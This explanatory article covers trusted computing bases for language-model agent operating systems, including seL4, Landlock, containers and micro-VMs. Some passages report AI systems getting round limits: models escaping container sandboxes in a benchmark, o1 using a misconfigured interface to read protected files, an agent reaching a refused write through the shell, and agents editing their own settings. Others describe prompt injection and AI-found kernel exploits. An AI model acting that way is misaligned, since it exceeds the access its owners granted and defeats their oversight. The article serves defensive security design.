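# Minimising the trusted computing base of agent operating systems: seL4, CHERI and trusted execution environments

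## What a trusted computing base is and why agents change the question

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. The property still holds even if everything outside the TCB is buggy or hostile. Engineers try to keep the TCB small because they have to get all of it right, and a smaller one is easier to check.

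The concept of a trusted computing base comes from military computing in the 1970s, when people with different security clearances needed to work on the same machine. Language-model agents have made it relevant again. An agent is a program in which a language model reads some input, picks an action (open a file, run a command, call a web service), reads the result and picks again. An agent operating system is the software layer that runs agents and controls their access to files, networks and passwords. Three technologies could make the base beneath that layer smaller or better checked. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, CHERI is a processor architecture in which the hardware checks every pointer, and trusted execution environments are processor features for protecting a program from the machine that runs it. How much each one helps depends on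 which property the agent's owner cares about.

### The layers of a machine

A processor runs code in at least two modes. Code in kernel mode has unrestricted access to memory and devices. Code in user mode can access only its own memory and must request anything else through a system call to the kernel, the part of the operating system that runs in kernel mode. Heiser, whose group developed seL4, points out in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2025) that an attacker who exploits a bug in kernel-mode code can do anything to the machine.

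A process is a running program with its own address space, the range of memory it can reach. The kernel sets up tables in the hardware so that one process cannot read or change another's memory.

A hypervisor runs one layer below the kernel and divides a physical computer into virtual machines, each of which looks like a whole computer to the software inside and runs its own operating system. It has more privilege than the kernels above it, so it can ordinarily observe and alter whatever they do. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, so a customer's kernel usually runs on a hypervisor that the customer has never inspected.

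### One agent, two properties

Suppose an agent reads its owner's mail and can sign payments. It runs under Linux on a rented virtual machine and keeps its working files in one folder. A separate signing process holds the key and returns only signatures. The owner wants a guarantee that the signing key never leaks and that the agent cannot write outside its folder.

| Component | For "the signing key never leaks" | For "the agent cannot write outside its folder" |
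|---|---|---|
| Signing process and its cryptographic library | Must never reveal the key in a reply, a log or a flawed signature | No role, unless it writes files on request |
| Linux kernel | Must keep other processes out of the signer's memory and the key file | Must check every write |
| Program that starts the agent | Must give it no access to the key | Must set the folder limit before the agent runs |
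| Services with wider rights, such as backup | Must not copy the key to a readable place | Must not write elsewhere at the agent's request |
| Hypervisor and boot firmware | Must not expose the virtual machine's memory | Must not alter the kernel or the disk |
| Processor | Must separate memory, also against leaks through timing | Must enforce the two modes; a timing leak does no direct harm |

The two lists overlap heavily, but a processor flaw that lets one program infer another's memory from timing breaks the secrecy of the key without affecting the guarantee about the folder. Small decisions also change what the TCB includes. If a developer puts the key in a configuration file that the agent's process can read, the TCB for the key's secrecy grows to include the agent's runtime, every library it loads and the language model itself, while the TCB for the folder stays the same.

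Neither guarantee stops a bad payment. A fraudulent email could lead the agent to request a signature on a transfer to a thief, who would get the money even though the key stayed secret and no file ended up in the wrong place. "The owner has approved every signed payment" is a different property with a different TCB, which includes the approval screen and the code that links what the owner saw to what the signer signed. A figure for "the size of the TCB" therefore means little without a named property.

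### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share computers, and asked a panel of specialists why it could not do this safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the obstacle as the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who can write and run arbitrary programs. The usual defence, a barrier around the machine and its vetted users, did nothing against a person already inside, so protection had to be built into whatever controls the execution of programs.

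The panel built its answer on the reference monitor. In this model, every reference by a program to another program, to data or to a device passes a check against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, a device) and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

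- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it. If the check lapses for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

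Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware had a register that confined a user's program to its own memory. For input and output, however, the program called the GCOS supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended, which violates the second requirement. If the supervisor itself is counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism runs to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As for tampering, testers had already broken into the system several times. Anderson gave such tests little weight as reassurance, because a failed break-in would only have left the system's security unknown, and no known team had failed yet.

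Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumed correct identification of users, physical protection of the equipment and working hardware. Those assumptions suit a rented machine in somebody else's building less well than they suited an Air Force base.

The Department of Defense turned these ideas into a grading scheme for commercial products, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. Schafer, who took part in the work, recalls drafts from May 1982 and the orange version of 15 August 1983 in his memoir, *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*. The department adopted the criteria as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*.

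The Orange Book defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. The definition is broad because the Pentagon wanted to grade commercial systems, many of which had checking code too large or tangled to meet Anderson's third requirement. A TCB could therefore be anything from a small security kernel to the entire system. Only the upper classes of the scheme required developers to keep code that was not needed for protection out of the TCB, and the top class, A1, added a formal specification of the design.

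Having a TCB does not show that a system is secure, because "trusted" means only that something is relied upon, while "trustworthy" means that there are good grounds for relying on it. Anyone who kept secrets on GCOS III trusted it, but the break-ins had shown that it was not trustworthy. A flawless calculator program with no access to the signing key is trustworthy but not trusted, since the key's secrecy does not depend on it. An engineer can make a system more trustworthy by moving components out of the TCB or by finding better evidence for those that stay.

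### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

An operating system can store Anderson's matrix by column or by row. Stored by column, it becomes a set of access control lists: each file carries a record of who may read or write it. Linux file permissions are a compressed form of this. Stored by row, it gives each program a collection of tokens called capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. (Linux has a feature also called capabilities, which is something else: a coarse set of permissions for system calls.)

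With access lists, the kernel decides whether to allow an access by checking the identity a program runs under. The program therefore has ambient authority, which means it can use the rights of whoever runs it without presenting a token for each access. Someone who downloads a tool to convert one document gives it access to all their documents by default. With capabilities, the user gives the tool one token to read the input and one to write the output, and the tool can access nothing else.

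*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how ambient authority led a company, Tymshare, to lose its billing records about eleven years earlier. Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX and recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user had learned the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and supplied it. Because the compiler's licence was valid, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging text over the billing records.

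The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. No single line of code was at fault. A privileged program that someone tricks into using its own rights on their behalf is called a confused deputy. Hardy found problems with the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused all names in SYSX, it would also refuse users with a legitimate claim to write there. If it refused only the billing file, somebody would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon met applications that needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen Boolean operators.

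Capabilities remove the ambiguity because each one both names a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler holds its own capability for the statistics file, and the user passes in another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

Heiser retells Hardy's story with a C compiler to show how ambient authority enlarges the TCB. The compiler has to check whether each write is proper, so it becomes part of the TCB, as does every other program that has extra rights and takes requests from untrusted clients. Heiser, who advocates a capability-based kernel, also says that access lists cannot solve the problem. Hardy's account supports a slightly weaker claim, that an access-list system can close any given hole, but only by adding rules and trusted programs.

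Capabilities also let a designer put a checking program between an agent and a resource. The agent cannot see what lies behind a capability, so what looks like a file can be a channel to a program that forwards valid requests and drops the rest. An agent could hold a capability to request payments of up to 200 euros to known accounts, without direct access to the signer. Both seL4 and CHERI build on capabilities, which the kernel protects in seL4 and the processor protects in CHERI.

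### What people mean by an agent operating system

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, define an agent operating system as a layer that manages the lifecycle, execution, coordination and governance of agents. They add that its behaviour at the boundary with the outside world must be deterministic, so the rules for handling a model's proposals must stay the same even when the proposals vary. They also explain that an ordinary operating system leaves gaps because, although the kernel can reclaim a process's memory when the process ends, an agent that stops may leave behind an unfinished request at a remote service or a valid access token held by someone else.

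Agent operating systems can be built without changing the kernel, and many are ordinary user-mode software. *AgentKernel* (2026), a competitor to the early system AIOS, describes the AIOS "kernel" as a web server that runs submitted agents inside its own process. *AgentOS* (2026) places an "Agent Kernel" on top of a conventional one. Other projects work at a lower level. KAOS builds a multi-agent operating system on Kylin Linux, and *Quine* (2026) makes each agent a native process so that the conventional kernel isolates it.

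The label matters less than what provides the isolation. A user-mode runtime adds itself to the TCB without removing the kernel below it. *Quine* observes that most frameworks run several agents in one process. Exception handlers then take the place of the hardware's separation of address spaces, and an agent that can run arbitrary code in that process can access the memory of all the others.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that a modern coding agent is already an operating system, because it allocates the machine's resources among tasks, mediates access to them through tool calls and keeps state between sessions. In their view, agents gained the functions of an operating system within about three years but still lack most of its protections.

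### Why the model counts as untrusted code

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It doesn't require a programming error in the usual sense. The runtime combines the developer's instructions, the owner's request, the contents of the email and the results of earlier actions into one long text, which the model continues. Suppose a stranger's email asks the assistant to send recent invoices to a new address. When the agent opens the email as part of a legitimate task, the stranger's request becomes part of the same text as the owner's. If the model follows it, the runtime sends the invoices with the owner's rights. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through an email, a web page or a file.

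Li and colleagues classify indirect injection as control-flow hijacking, an old attack in which crafted input diverts a program into doing what the attacker wants. The comparison is better at describing the effect than at suggesting a defence. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but a model receives instructions and data together as text, which makes it hard for defences to separate them.

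An agent that can write and run programs closely resembles Anderson's malicious user because it has legitimate access and can execute arbitrary code. A single email can turn it from cooperative to hostile halfway through a task, so vetting it beforehand provides little assurance.

For security, an untrusted user is a better analogy for the model than the kernel or the processor, both of which belong to the TCB in a classical machine. A study by Pirch and colleagues, discussed by Li and colleagues, uses this analogy. Popular metaphors obscure the point. Andrej Karpathy's "LLM OS" makes the model the kernel, and Li and colleagues treat it as the processor, though they also conclude that the monitor has to stand outside the model. They argue that rules in the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model can disregard a rule, an attacker's text can contradict it, and no known analysis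 covers everything the model might do. Checks written in code can also fail if they are in the wrong place. In the coding agents they tested, the checks belonged to individual tools, so a write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell.

Sharma and Shah place the policy engine, the mediation layer, the sandbox controls and the audit log inside the TCB, and the language model outside it. The TCB must also include the kernel and hardware that the sandbox depends on. Sharma and Shah acknowledge as a weakness that some policies rely on a classifier to judge, say, whether a document is confidential, and that the classifier is itself a probabilistic model outside the enforcement core. If a rule forbids sending confidential documents, any that the classifier misses can still be sent, so the classifier is part of the TCB for that rule.

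Capabilities have a related limit. They protected the compiler because its code fixed which token went with which output. A model that holds one token for answering mail and another for signing payments has no fixed code to choose between them, so an injected sentence can make it use the wrong one. Capabilities can still guarantee that the agent never exceeds the rights it holds, whichever text it follows.

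Treating the model as untrusted therefore means choosing properties that hold whatever it outputs. These can include a rule that no payment exceeds 200 euros or goes to an unlisted account, but not a guarantee that the agent pays only genuine invoices if the model decides which invoices are genuine.

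## The evidence that a smaller trusted base is safer

A rule such as "no payment exceeds 200 euros" holds only if the code that enforces it works. For the mail-reading agent described above, that code includes the whole Linux kernel. Advocates of a smaller trusted base argue that the number of bugs is roughly proportional to the number of lines of code. Their case rests partly on arithmetic and partly on the record of real vulnerabilities, which has recently grown much longer because of language models.

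### Bugs per thousand lines

Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per thousand source lines of code (kSLOC), taken from a 2004 study of software reuse. At that rate, a kernel the size of seL4, which has 10 to 12 kSLOC, would contain 10 to 36 bugs. Linux has more than 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and would contain 40,000 to 120,000 bugs, more than 3,000 times as many.

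Absolute bug counts are uncertain. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, cite estimates that range from 0.5 bugs per thousand lines of source code at best to 6 on average. Even using the lowest figure, they estimated that Linux, which then had 26 million lines, contained 13,000 bugs.

The ratio is more reliable, but only if both kernels have the same density of bugs. Density depends on the difficulty of the code, the programming language and the way the developers work. Heiser suspects that the number of bugs grows faster than the number of lines, which would widen the gap. But he also describes seL4's functions as highly interdependent, so a line of seL4 may be harder to get right than a line of a simple driver (the code that operates one device). Because seL4 has been proved correct, the figure of 10 to 36 applies to ordinary code of that length rather than to seL4 itself.

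The two kernels also do different jobs. Linux includes file systems, networking and thousands of drivers, while seL4 has none of these. An agent on seL4 still needs such services and gets them from user-mode programs, which are part of the TCB for any property that depends on them. These programs can be much smaller than their Linux counterparts. Heiser reports that an Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, against 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. The fair comparison is between Linux and seL4 plus the services in use, and that ratio is unlikely to stay in the thousands.

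### Why line count is a poor measure

An attacker can only exploit code they can reach. Much of Linux supports hardware that a given machine doesn't have, and most builds leave that code out. Greg KH, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, advises administrators in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) to compare the files in their own kernel with the files affected by each CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). He writes that this leaves only about 10% of the entries to worry about on a normal system.

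OpenAI's October 2026 audit of Linux shows how much the amount of exposed kernel code can matter. The Russian-language news site OpenNET (2026) reports in *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* that OpenAI's models found 1,724 vulnerabilities and, for 948 of them, produced a working exploit that gives an ordinary local user root (administrator) powers. These exploits worked on typical Linux distributions with standard defences switched on. Only 21 worked in the hardened set-up that Google uses for its kernelCTF hacking contest, which exposes less of the kernel. The length of the Linux source code explains none of this drop, though other hardening may explain part of it.

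The privilege that code runs with matters as well as its size. Linux runs most drivers in kernel mode, so a bug in the driver for a wireless device can expose the signing key. If the same driver, with the same number of lines, ran in user mode, the bug would give an attacker only what the driver is allowed to access.

A small kernel can still be flawed, and being small helps only if someone checks the kernel. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, all commercial operating systems built on microkernels.

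### What a microkernel would have prevented

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit directly. They collected all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10) as of late 2017. They then imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4, running a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. For each vulnerability, they asked what an attacker could do to that application if the imagined system had the same flaw, always assuming the worst case. Two authors scored each entry separately, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three entries that had too little information to judge, leaving 112.

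| What the attacker could still do to the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Nothing, if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Only deny it a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| Read or alter its data through a service it uses | 43 | 38% |
| As much as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in a driver for wireless peripherals falls in the first row. On Linux it could let an attacker run code in the kernel, but in user mode the driver could do little beyond talking to the Wi-Fi service. The second row includes a bug in how Linux managed memory pages on some Nexus phones. Any kernel has to manage memory pages itself, so moving code out of the kernel would not have helped, but a proof of correctness would have ruled out the bug. A touchscreen driver flaw in the last row allowed an attacker to replace a phone's firmware.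 Firmware runs before the kernel starts, so a verified kernel offers no protection.

The paper's headline result is that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. That figure includes 43 cases in which the attacker could still read or alter data, some of which would matter a great deal to someone guarding a signing key. The stricter figure is 40%. The system's structure accounts for 29 points of that and the proof for 11, so most of the gain would be available without formal verification.

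These numbers are best treated as rough, because Heiser, who leads the work on seL4, did all the scoring with his co-authors, and some of the judgements were close. For example, the paper's text classes a flaw in the ext4 file system as one that only denies service, on the assumption that the application encrypts its files, but the results table puts it in the more serious group. Heiser and his co-authors concede that most present applications aren't written to distrust the services beneath them in this way.

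The sample is also lopsided. Of the 115 entries, 74 have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, and nine with consecutive numbers received the same score, which suggests that they came from one batch of similar bugs. The reported statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points does not account for clustering or errors of judgement.

A larger problem is that the study counts only Linux bugs. A complete operating system built on seL4 would have bugs of its own in its drivers, file system and the code connecting them, but no such system existed to examine. The study is therefore decent evidence that isolation would have contained many of Linux's worst flaws, but weak evidence about how many serious flaws an seL4-based system would have.

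### Language models as bug hunters

In 2018, finding a new kernel vulnerability still took skilled people, whose time was scarce. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost less than 20,000 dollars and produced several dozen other findings. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, almost never turned a vulnerability into a working exploit. On one set of Firefox flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

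Anthropic was describing its own product, so outside checks matter. By April, its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The results were weaker in a larger sample, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update. It covers 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

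The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago and now receives five to ten a day, most of which are now correct, according to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Many concern obscure drivers, and maintainers have begun to delete old code that gets more bug reports than it has users.

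OpenAI's audit cost 1.21 million dollars, or about 1,280 dollars for each of the 948 root exploits. OpenNET notes that hacking contests pay between 20,000 and 70,000 dollars for one. The models first narrowed the search to the 2.8 million lines that looked most promising, about 7% of the kernel, and the 1,724 vulnerabilities amount to roughly 0.6 per kSLOC of that code. The old rule of thumb of 1 to 3 bugs per kSLOC counted bugs of every kind, most of which are no use to an attacker. Finding 0.6 vulnerabilities per kSLOC in one search, in code that people have reviewed for decades, suggests that the rule was not too pessimistic about Linux, at least in its riskier parts.

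Bug-finding models could also eventually make a large kernel nearly as safe as a small one, if developers fix the bugs the models find. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage in the long run. For now, though, fixing is slow. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of those reports were recent.

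It is also hard to know when a search is finished. Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the model in the October audit, GPT-5.6 Cyber, found about five times as many routes to root as another OpenAI model had in July, even though developers had been patching in between. Tux Machines' *Fuzzing or Fuzz Hype in Relation to Linux Bugs* (2026) carries a news item about the Bad Epoll vulnerability. Mythos Preview had reviewed the section of Linux that contained it and found a related flaw, but a human found Bad Epoll.

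A smaller kernel is cheaper to search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI spent about 43 cents per line searched, including the cost of exploits. At that rate, searching all of a 12,000-line kernel would cost around 5,000 dollars. An attacker could afford that too, but the developers could repeat the search with every new model and after every code change, and they would have few findings to fix. Nobody can currently search 40 million lines that often and fix everything found.

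### When the kernel is not what fails

Many agents run in containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's kernel and rely on it to keep them apart. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured how often models can break out of a container. Their test, SandboxEscapeBench, comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute and has 18 tasks. In each task, the model has a command line inside a container and is told to escape, but not how. It succeeds if it reads a specific file on the host. The host is a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no damage.

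Every task contains a known weakness. In four tasks it is in the software that manages groups of containers, in eight it is in the settings and programs that run a single container, and in six it is in the kernel. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, escaped in about half of their attempts. They did well on tasks that would take a professional less than half an hour, succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level, and always failed at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

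Soon after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested newer models, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. The newer models could use 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt instead of 2.5 million, so the improvement isn't all due to the models. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding.

Because the weaknesses were planted and nobody was watching for an attack, these rates don't predict how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained container, but they do show that a capable model will soon escape from one with a known vulnerability. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and to put containers inside it. That adds the hypervisor to the TCB, and hypervisors have bugs too. Tux Machines lists reports of a 16-year-old flaw in KVM, the hypervisor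 built into Linux, that let software in a virtual machine escape to the host.

While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways to escape. Two used the virtual machine's default login credentials, and one used a kernel flaw included by accident. The researchers also describe a 2024 incident in which OpenAI's o1, during a security test, found a misconfigured control interface for the container software and used it to read protected files.

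The default credentials and the exposed interface were configuration mistakes, and a verified microkernel would have enforced them just as reliably as Linux did. Passwords, network rules and container settings all belong to the TCB for "the agent cannot leave its sandbox", and replacing Linux with a smaller kernel does not change them. Someone who runs agents on Linux today would probably gain more from correcting those settings and installing patches promptly than from changing the kernel. The benefits that Biggs and colleagues estimated only appear once the configuration is right, because until then an attacker does not need a kernel bug.

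## What present agent operating systems trust

Suppose a fraudulent email leads the mail-reading agent to add a command to its owner's shell start-up file, which runs at every login. The write should fail because the file is outside the agent's folder, the only place the agent may write. Agent systems enforce this limit in the agent's own process, the kernel, a container or a small virtual machine, and each choice gives a different TCB.

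### From the model's text to the disk

The model produces only text, in this case a structured request that names a tool ("write file"), a path and the new contents. The agent's runtime parses the request, finds the tool and passes it the path and contents. The tool calls a library function, which makes a system call, and the processor switches to kernel mode. The kernel follows the path to a file, compares the file's permissions with the identity of the process, and passes the data to the file system and the disk driver.

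Ordinary Linux permissions allow this write, because the agent runs under its owner's account and the owner may edit the file. Stopping it requires an additional check.

The model can also call a shell tool to make the same change. The runtime then passes a line of text to a command shell, which starts other programs that make their own system calls. Checking that line would require predicting what all those programs will do.

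### A check in the agent's own process

The simplest arrangement is a function in the runtime that checks that the path is inside the permitted folder before calling the tool. The function must resolve ".." and symbolic links (file names that point to other files) exactly as the kernel will, and the links must not change between the check and the write. Every other tool that can write files needs the same check, and no other code in the process can be allowed to change the rule or make the system call directly. The TCB therefore includes the kernel, the runtime, the language interpreter, every tool and every library.

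According to *AgentKernel*, the policy engine in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a library that evaluates rules before each tool call, and any code with access to the interpreter can alter or skip those rules. Microsoft acknowledges this limit, describing the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

AIOS has a similar weakness. It gives agents a set of calls, modelled on system calls, for using the language model, memory and tools. Agents inside the AIOS server share its Python address space, so they can bypass those calls and use the server's internals directly, according to *AgentKernel*. Agents that connect from outside cannot, but the server does not authenticate them, and its permission manager is only a stub.

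Li and colleagues tested where the checks sit in three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, to show what the software blocks regardless of the model's behaviour. In others, the same OpenAI model drove all three agents. The refused write mentioned earlier, which then succeeded through the shell, occurred in Gemini CLI. Its file tool blocks writes outside the workspace even in the mode that skips approval prompts. In four of five runs with a real model, the model turned to the shell after the file tool refused the write, and in the fifth it used the shell without first being refused. With approval prompts off, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, which violates Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

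Secrets were no better protected from other processes under the same account. In all three agents, one process could read another's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for web services. When Li and colleagues asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the secret in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret every time, but the software would not have prevented it from printing the secret.

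These tests are part of a wider survey in which Li and colleagues looked for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in present agents. They judged that 11 exist in essentially the same form, 26 exist but depend on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses, and 65 are missing. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as separate privilege levels, limits on resources, and logs that the agent cannot rewrite.

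Experiments back only 25 of the 116 verdicts. Of those, 16 matched the earlier analysis, 7 became more precise and 2 changed from "missing" to "degraded". Another 84 rest on the researchers' reading of documentation and designs. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, but the paper's title uses the term as a metaphor. A coding agent runs in user mode with all its user's rights, and the kernel can still restrict it.

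### Rules that the kernel enforces

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up rights, such as writing outside one folder. Every program it starts inherits the restriction, and none of them can lift it. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. The open-source tool nono uses both to confine agents.

With Landlock, the program that starts the agent sets the rule before starting it. The kernel works out which file the path leads to, then refuses the fraudulent write, whether the request came from the file tool, the shell or a program that the shell started. The TCB for this rule no longer includes the parser, the tools, the libraries or the interpreter, but it still includes the starting program, the rule itself and the kernel.

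A related Linux feature, seccomp, filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. It cannot read the path in a request to open a file, so it cannot enforce the folder rule. It can still block calls that the agent never needs, which leaves an attacker less kernel code to search for bugs.

A third mechanism, eBPF, allows an administrator to load small programs into a running kernel and attach them to events such as the opening of a file. *AgentKernel* proposes to use it for rules that change with every tool call. Before a tool starts, a privileged program would compute which files and network addresses this particular call may use and load that list into the kernel. The paper writes the list as

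Allow(t) = SemanticEval(t, S_max, M_t, taint)

where t is the tool call, S_max is the most that the agent may ever do, M_t is the set of permissions that the tool declares, and taint marks information from untrusted sources.

A list made for one call can be much tighter than a rule that has to cover a whole session. However, the kernel enforces whatever list it receives, so the TCB again includes the code that computes the list, along with the labels and declarations that code reads. *AgentKernel* limits the damage by taking the intersection of all the permissions that apply. If the developer allows the agent's folder and the downloads folder, and the owner allows only the agent's folder, the agent can use only its own folder. A wrong label or an over-generous declaration then cannot take the agent beyond S_max, but a bug in the code that computes the list still could.

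### Containers and small virtual machines

In a container, the agent cannot reach the start-up file. The kernel gives the container's processes their own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, so the path in the fraudulent request leads to nothing or to a harmless file of the same name. This protection depends on the container software building that view correctly and on the owner not including the home directory in it. The same kernel still handles every system call. A container therefore removes the agent's own code from the TCB, as Landlock does, but leaves the kernel in and adds the container software and its settings. Most of the weaknesses in the container escape tests described earlier were in these additions rather than in the kernel.

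A micro-VM gives the agent its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs these small virtual machines with only a few simulated devices. The owner can put the agent's folder on a virtual disk and attach nothing else. When the agent writes a file, its system call goes to the guest kernel inside the virtual machine, which turns it into a request to write blocks of the virtual disk. Firecracker checks the request and makes an ordinary system call to the host, which writes to the file that stores the disk's contents.

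An attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but cannot reach the start-up file without another flaw in Firecracker, in KVM (the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines), in the few other host functions that Firecracker uses, or in the processor. The guest kernel is outside the TCB only while the data being protected is outside the virtual machine. If the owner moves the signing process into the agent's virtual machine, the guest kernel is back in the TCB for the secrecy of the key.

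gVisor, from Google, lies between a container and a micro-VM. It intercepts the agent's system calls and answers them in a user-mode program that reimplements much of Linux. That program makes a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. A bug that depends on an unusual system call is then much harder to reach, at the price of adding a second, partial implementation of Linux to the TCB.

The table compares the other arrangements with a check in the agent's process, for the rule that the agent cannot write outside its folder.

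| Arrangement | Leaves the TCB | Joins the TCB | What hostile code can reach in the host kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the agent's process | – | – | Everything open to the owner's account |
| Kernel sandbox (Landlock, Seatbelt) | Runtime, interpreter, tools, libraries | Program that sets the rules | The same, less whatever a filter such as seccomp blocks |
| Kernel sandbox with a list for each call (eBPF) | Tool code, libraries, programs started by the shell | Privileged program that computes the lists, and its inputs | The same |
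| Container | Runtime, interpreter, tools, libraries | Container software, its settings and shared folders | The same, less whatever its filter blocks |
| gVisor | As for a container, plus direct use of most host system calls | User-mode reimplementation of Linux | A restricted set of calls |
| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | As for a container, plus the kernel that the agent uses | Firecracker, KVM, the processor's virtualisation features | KVM and the few calls that Firecracker makes |

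The host kernel is in the TCB in every row. The arrangements in the lower rows let the agent reach less of the kernel's code, but a flaw in the code it can still reach can give an attacker the whole machine. None of the arrangements replaces the host kernel with something small enough to verify.

### What the research systems trust

Some of the research systems exist as software with test results, while others are designs on paper.

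Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a working runtime for agents that write their own tools, start further agents and continue across sessions. Its main rule is that an agent may gain new ways to ask for things without gaining any rights over existing resources. Before an operation touches a file or a remote service, six conditions must hold together:

- the agent's process is live
- it holds a capability for the resource
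- the current task permits the operation
- a fixed policy or a person approves it
- enough of the budget remains
- the operation goes through one of the runtime's defined functions

Human approval cannot replace a missing capability. The function that accesses the resource performs the check, so an agent cannot avoid it by switching to another tool in the runtime.

Zhang gives an unusually complete list of what must be trusted. The TCB contains the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, the services that carry out operations, and the person who grants approvals. If the owner turns on the graphical interface, the TCB also includes the web-browser technology that draws it. A tool server that runs as a local program has the rights of the host account, and Zhang does not claim to provide a kernel-grade sandbox.

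The runtime performed 119 operations across 33 scripted tasks. None was unauthorised, and the runtime refused no operation wrongly. When a simple wrapper around each tool replaced the runtime, 20 of 29 operations were unauthorised. Removing single parts of the runtime did less harm. For example, without the rule that a new agent receives no more rights than its parent, 1 of 120 operations was unauthorised. Zhang also ran 12 tasks with a real model, and all 12 passed the safety checks, including some tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material.

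These are good results for the runtime's logic. But the author designed both the tasks and the deliberately weakened comparisons, and warns that the results don't measure risk in open use. They also provide little evidence about attacks that exploit the interpreter or the kernel, both of which the design assumes to be correct.

*AgentKernel* is a much more ambitious design with much less evidence. It places controls on the agent's identity, incoming text, memory and actions. A remote registry would sign each agent's identity card, and a local service would hold its keys. The agent would reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters. The paper offers security arguments but leaves formal proofs and realistic tests of performance and security to later work.

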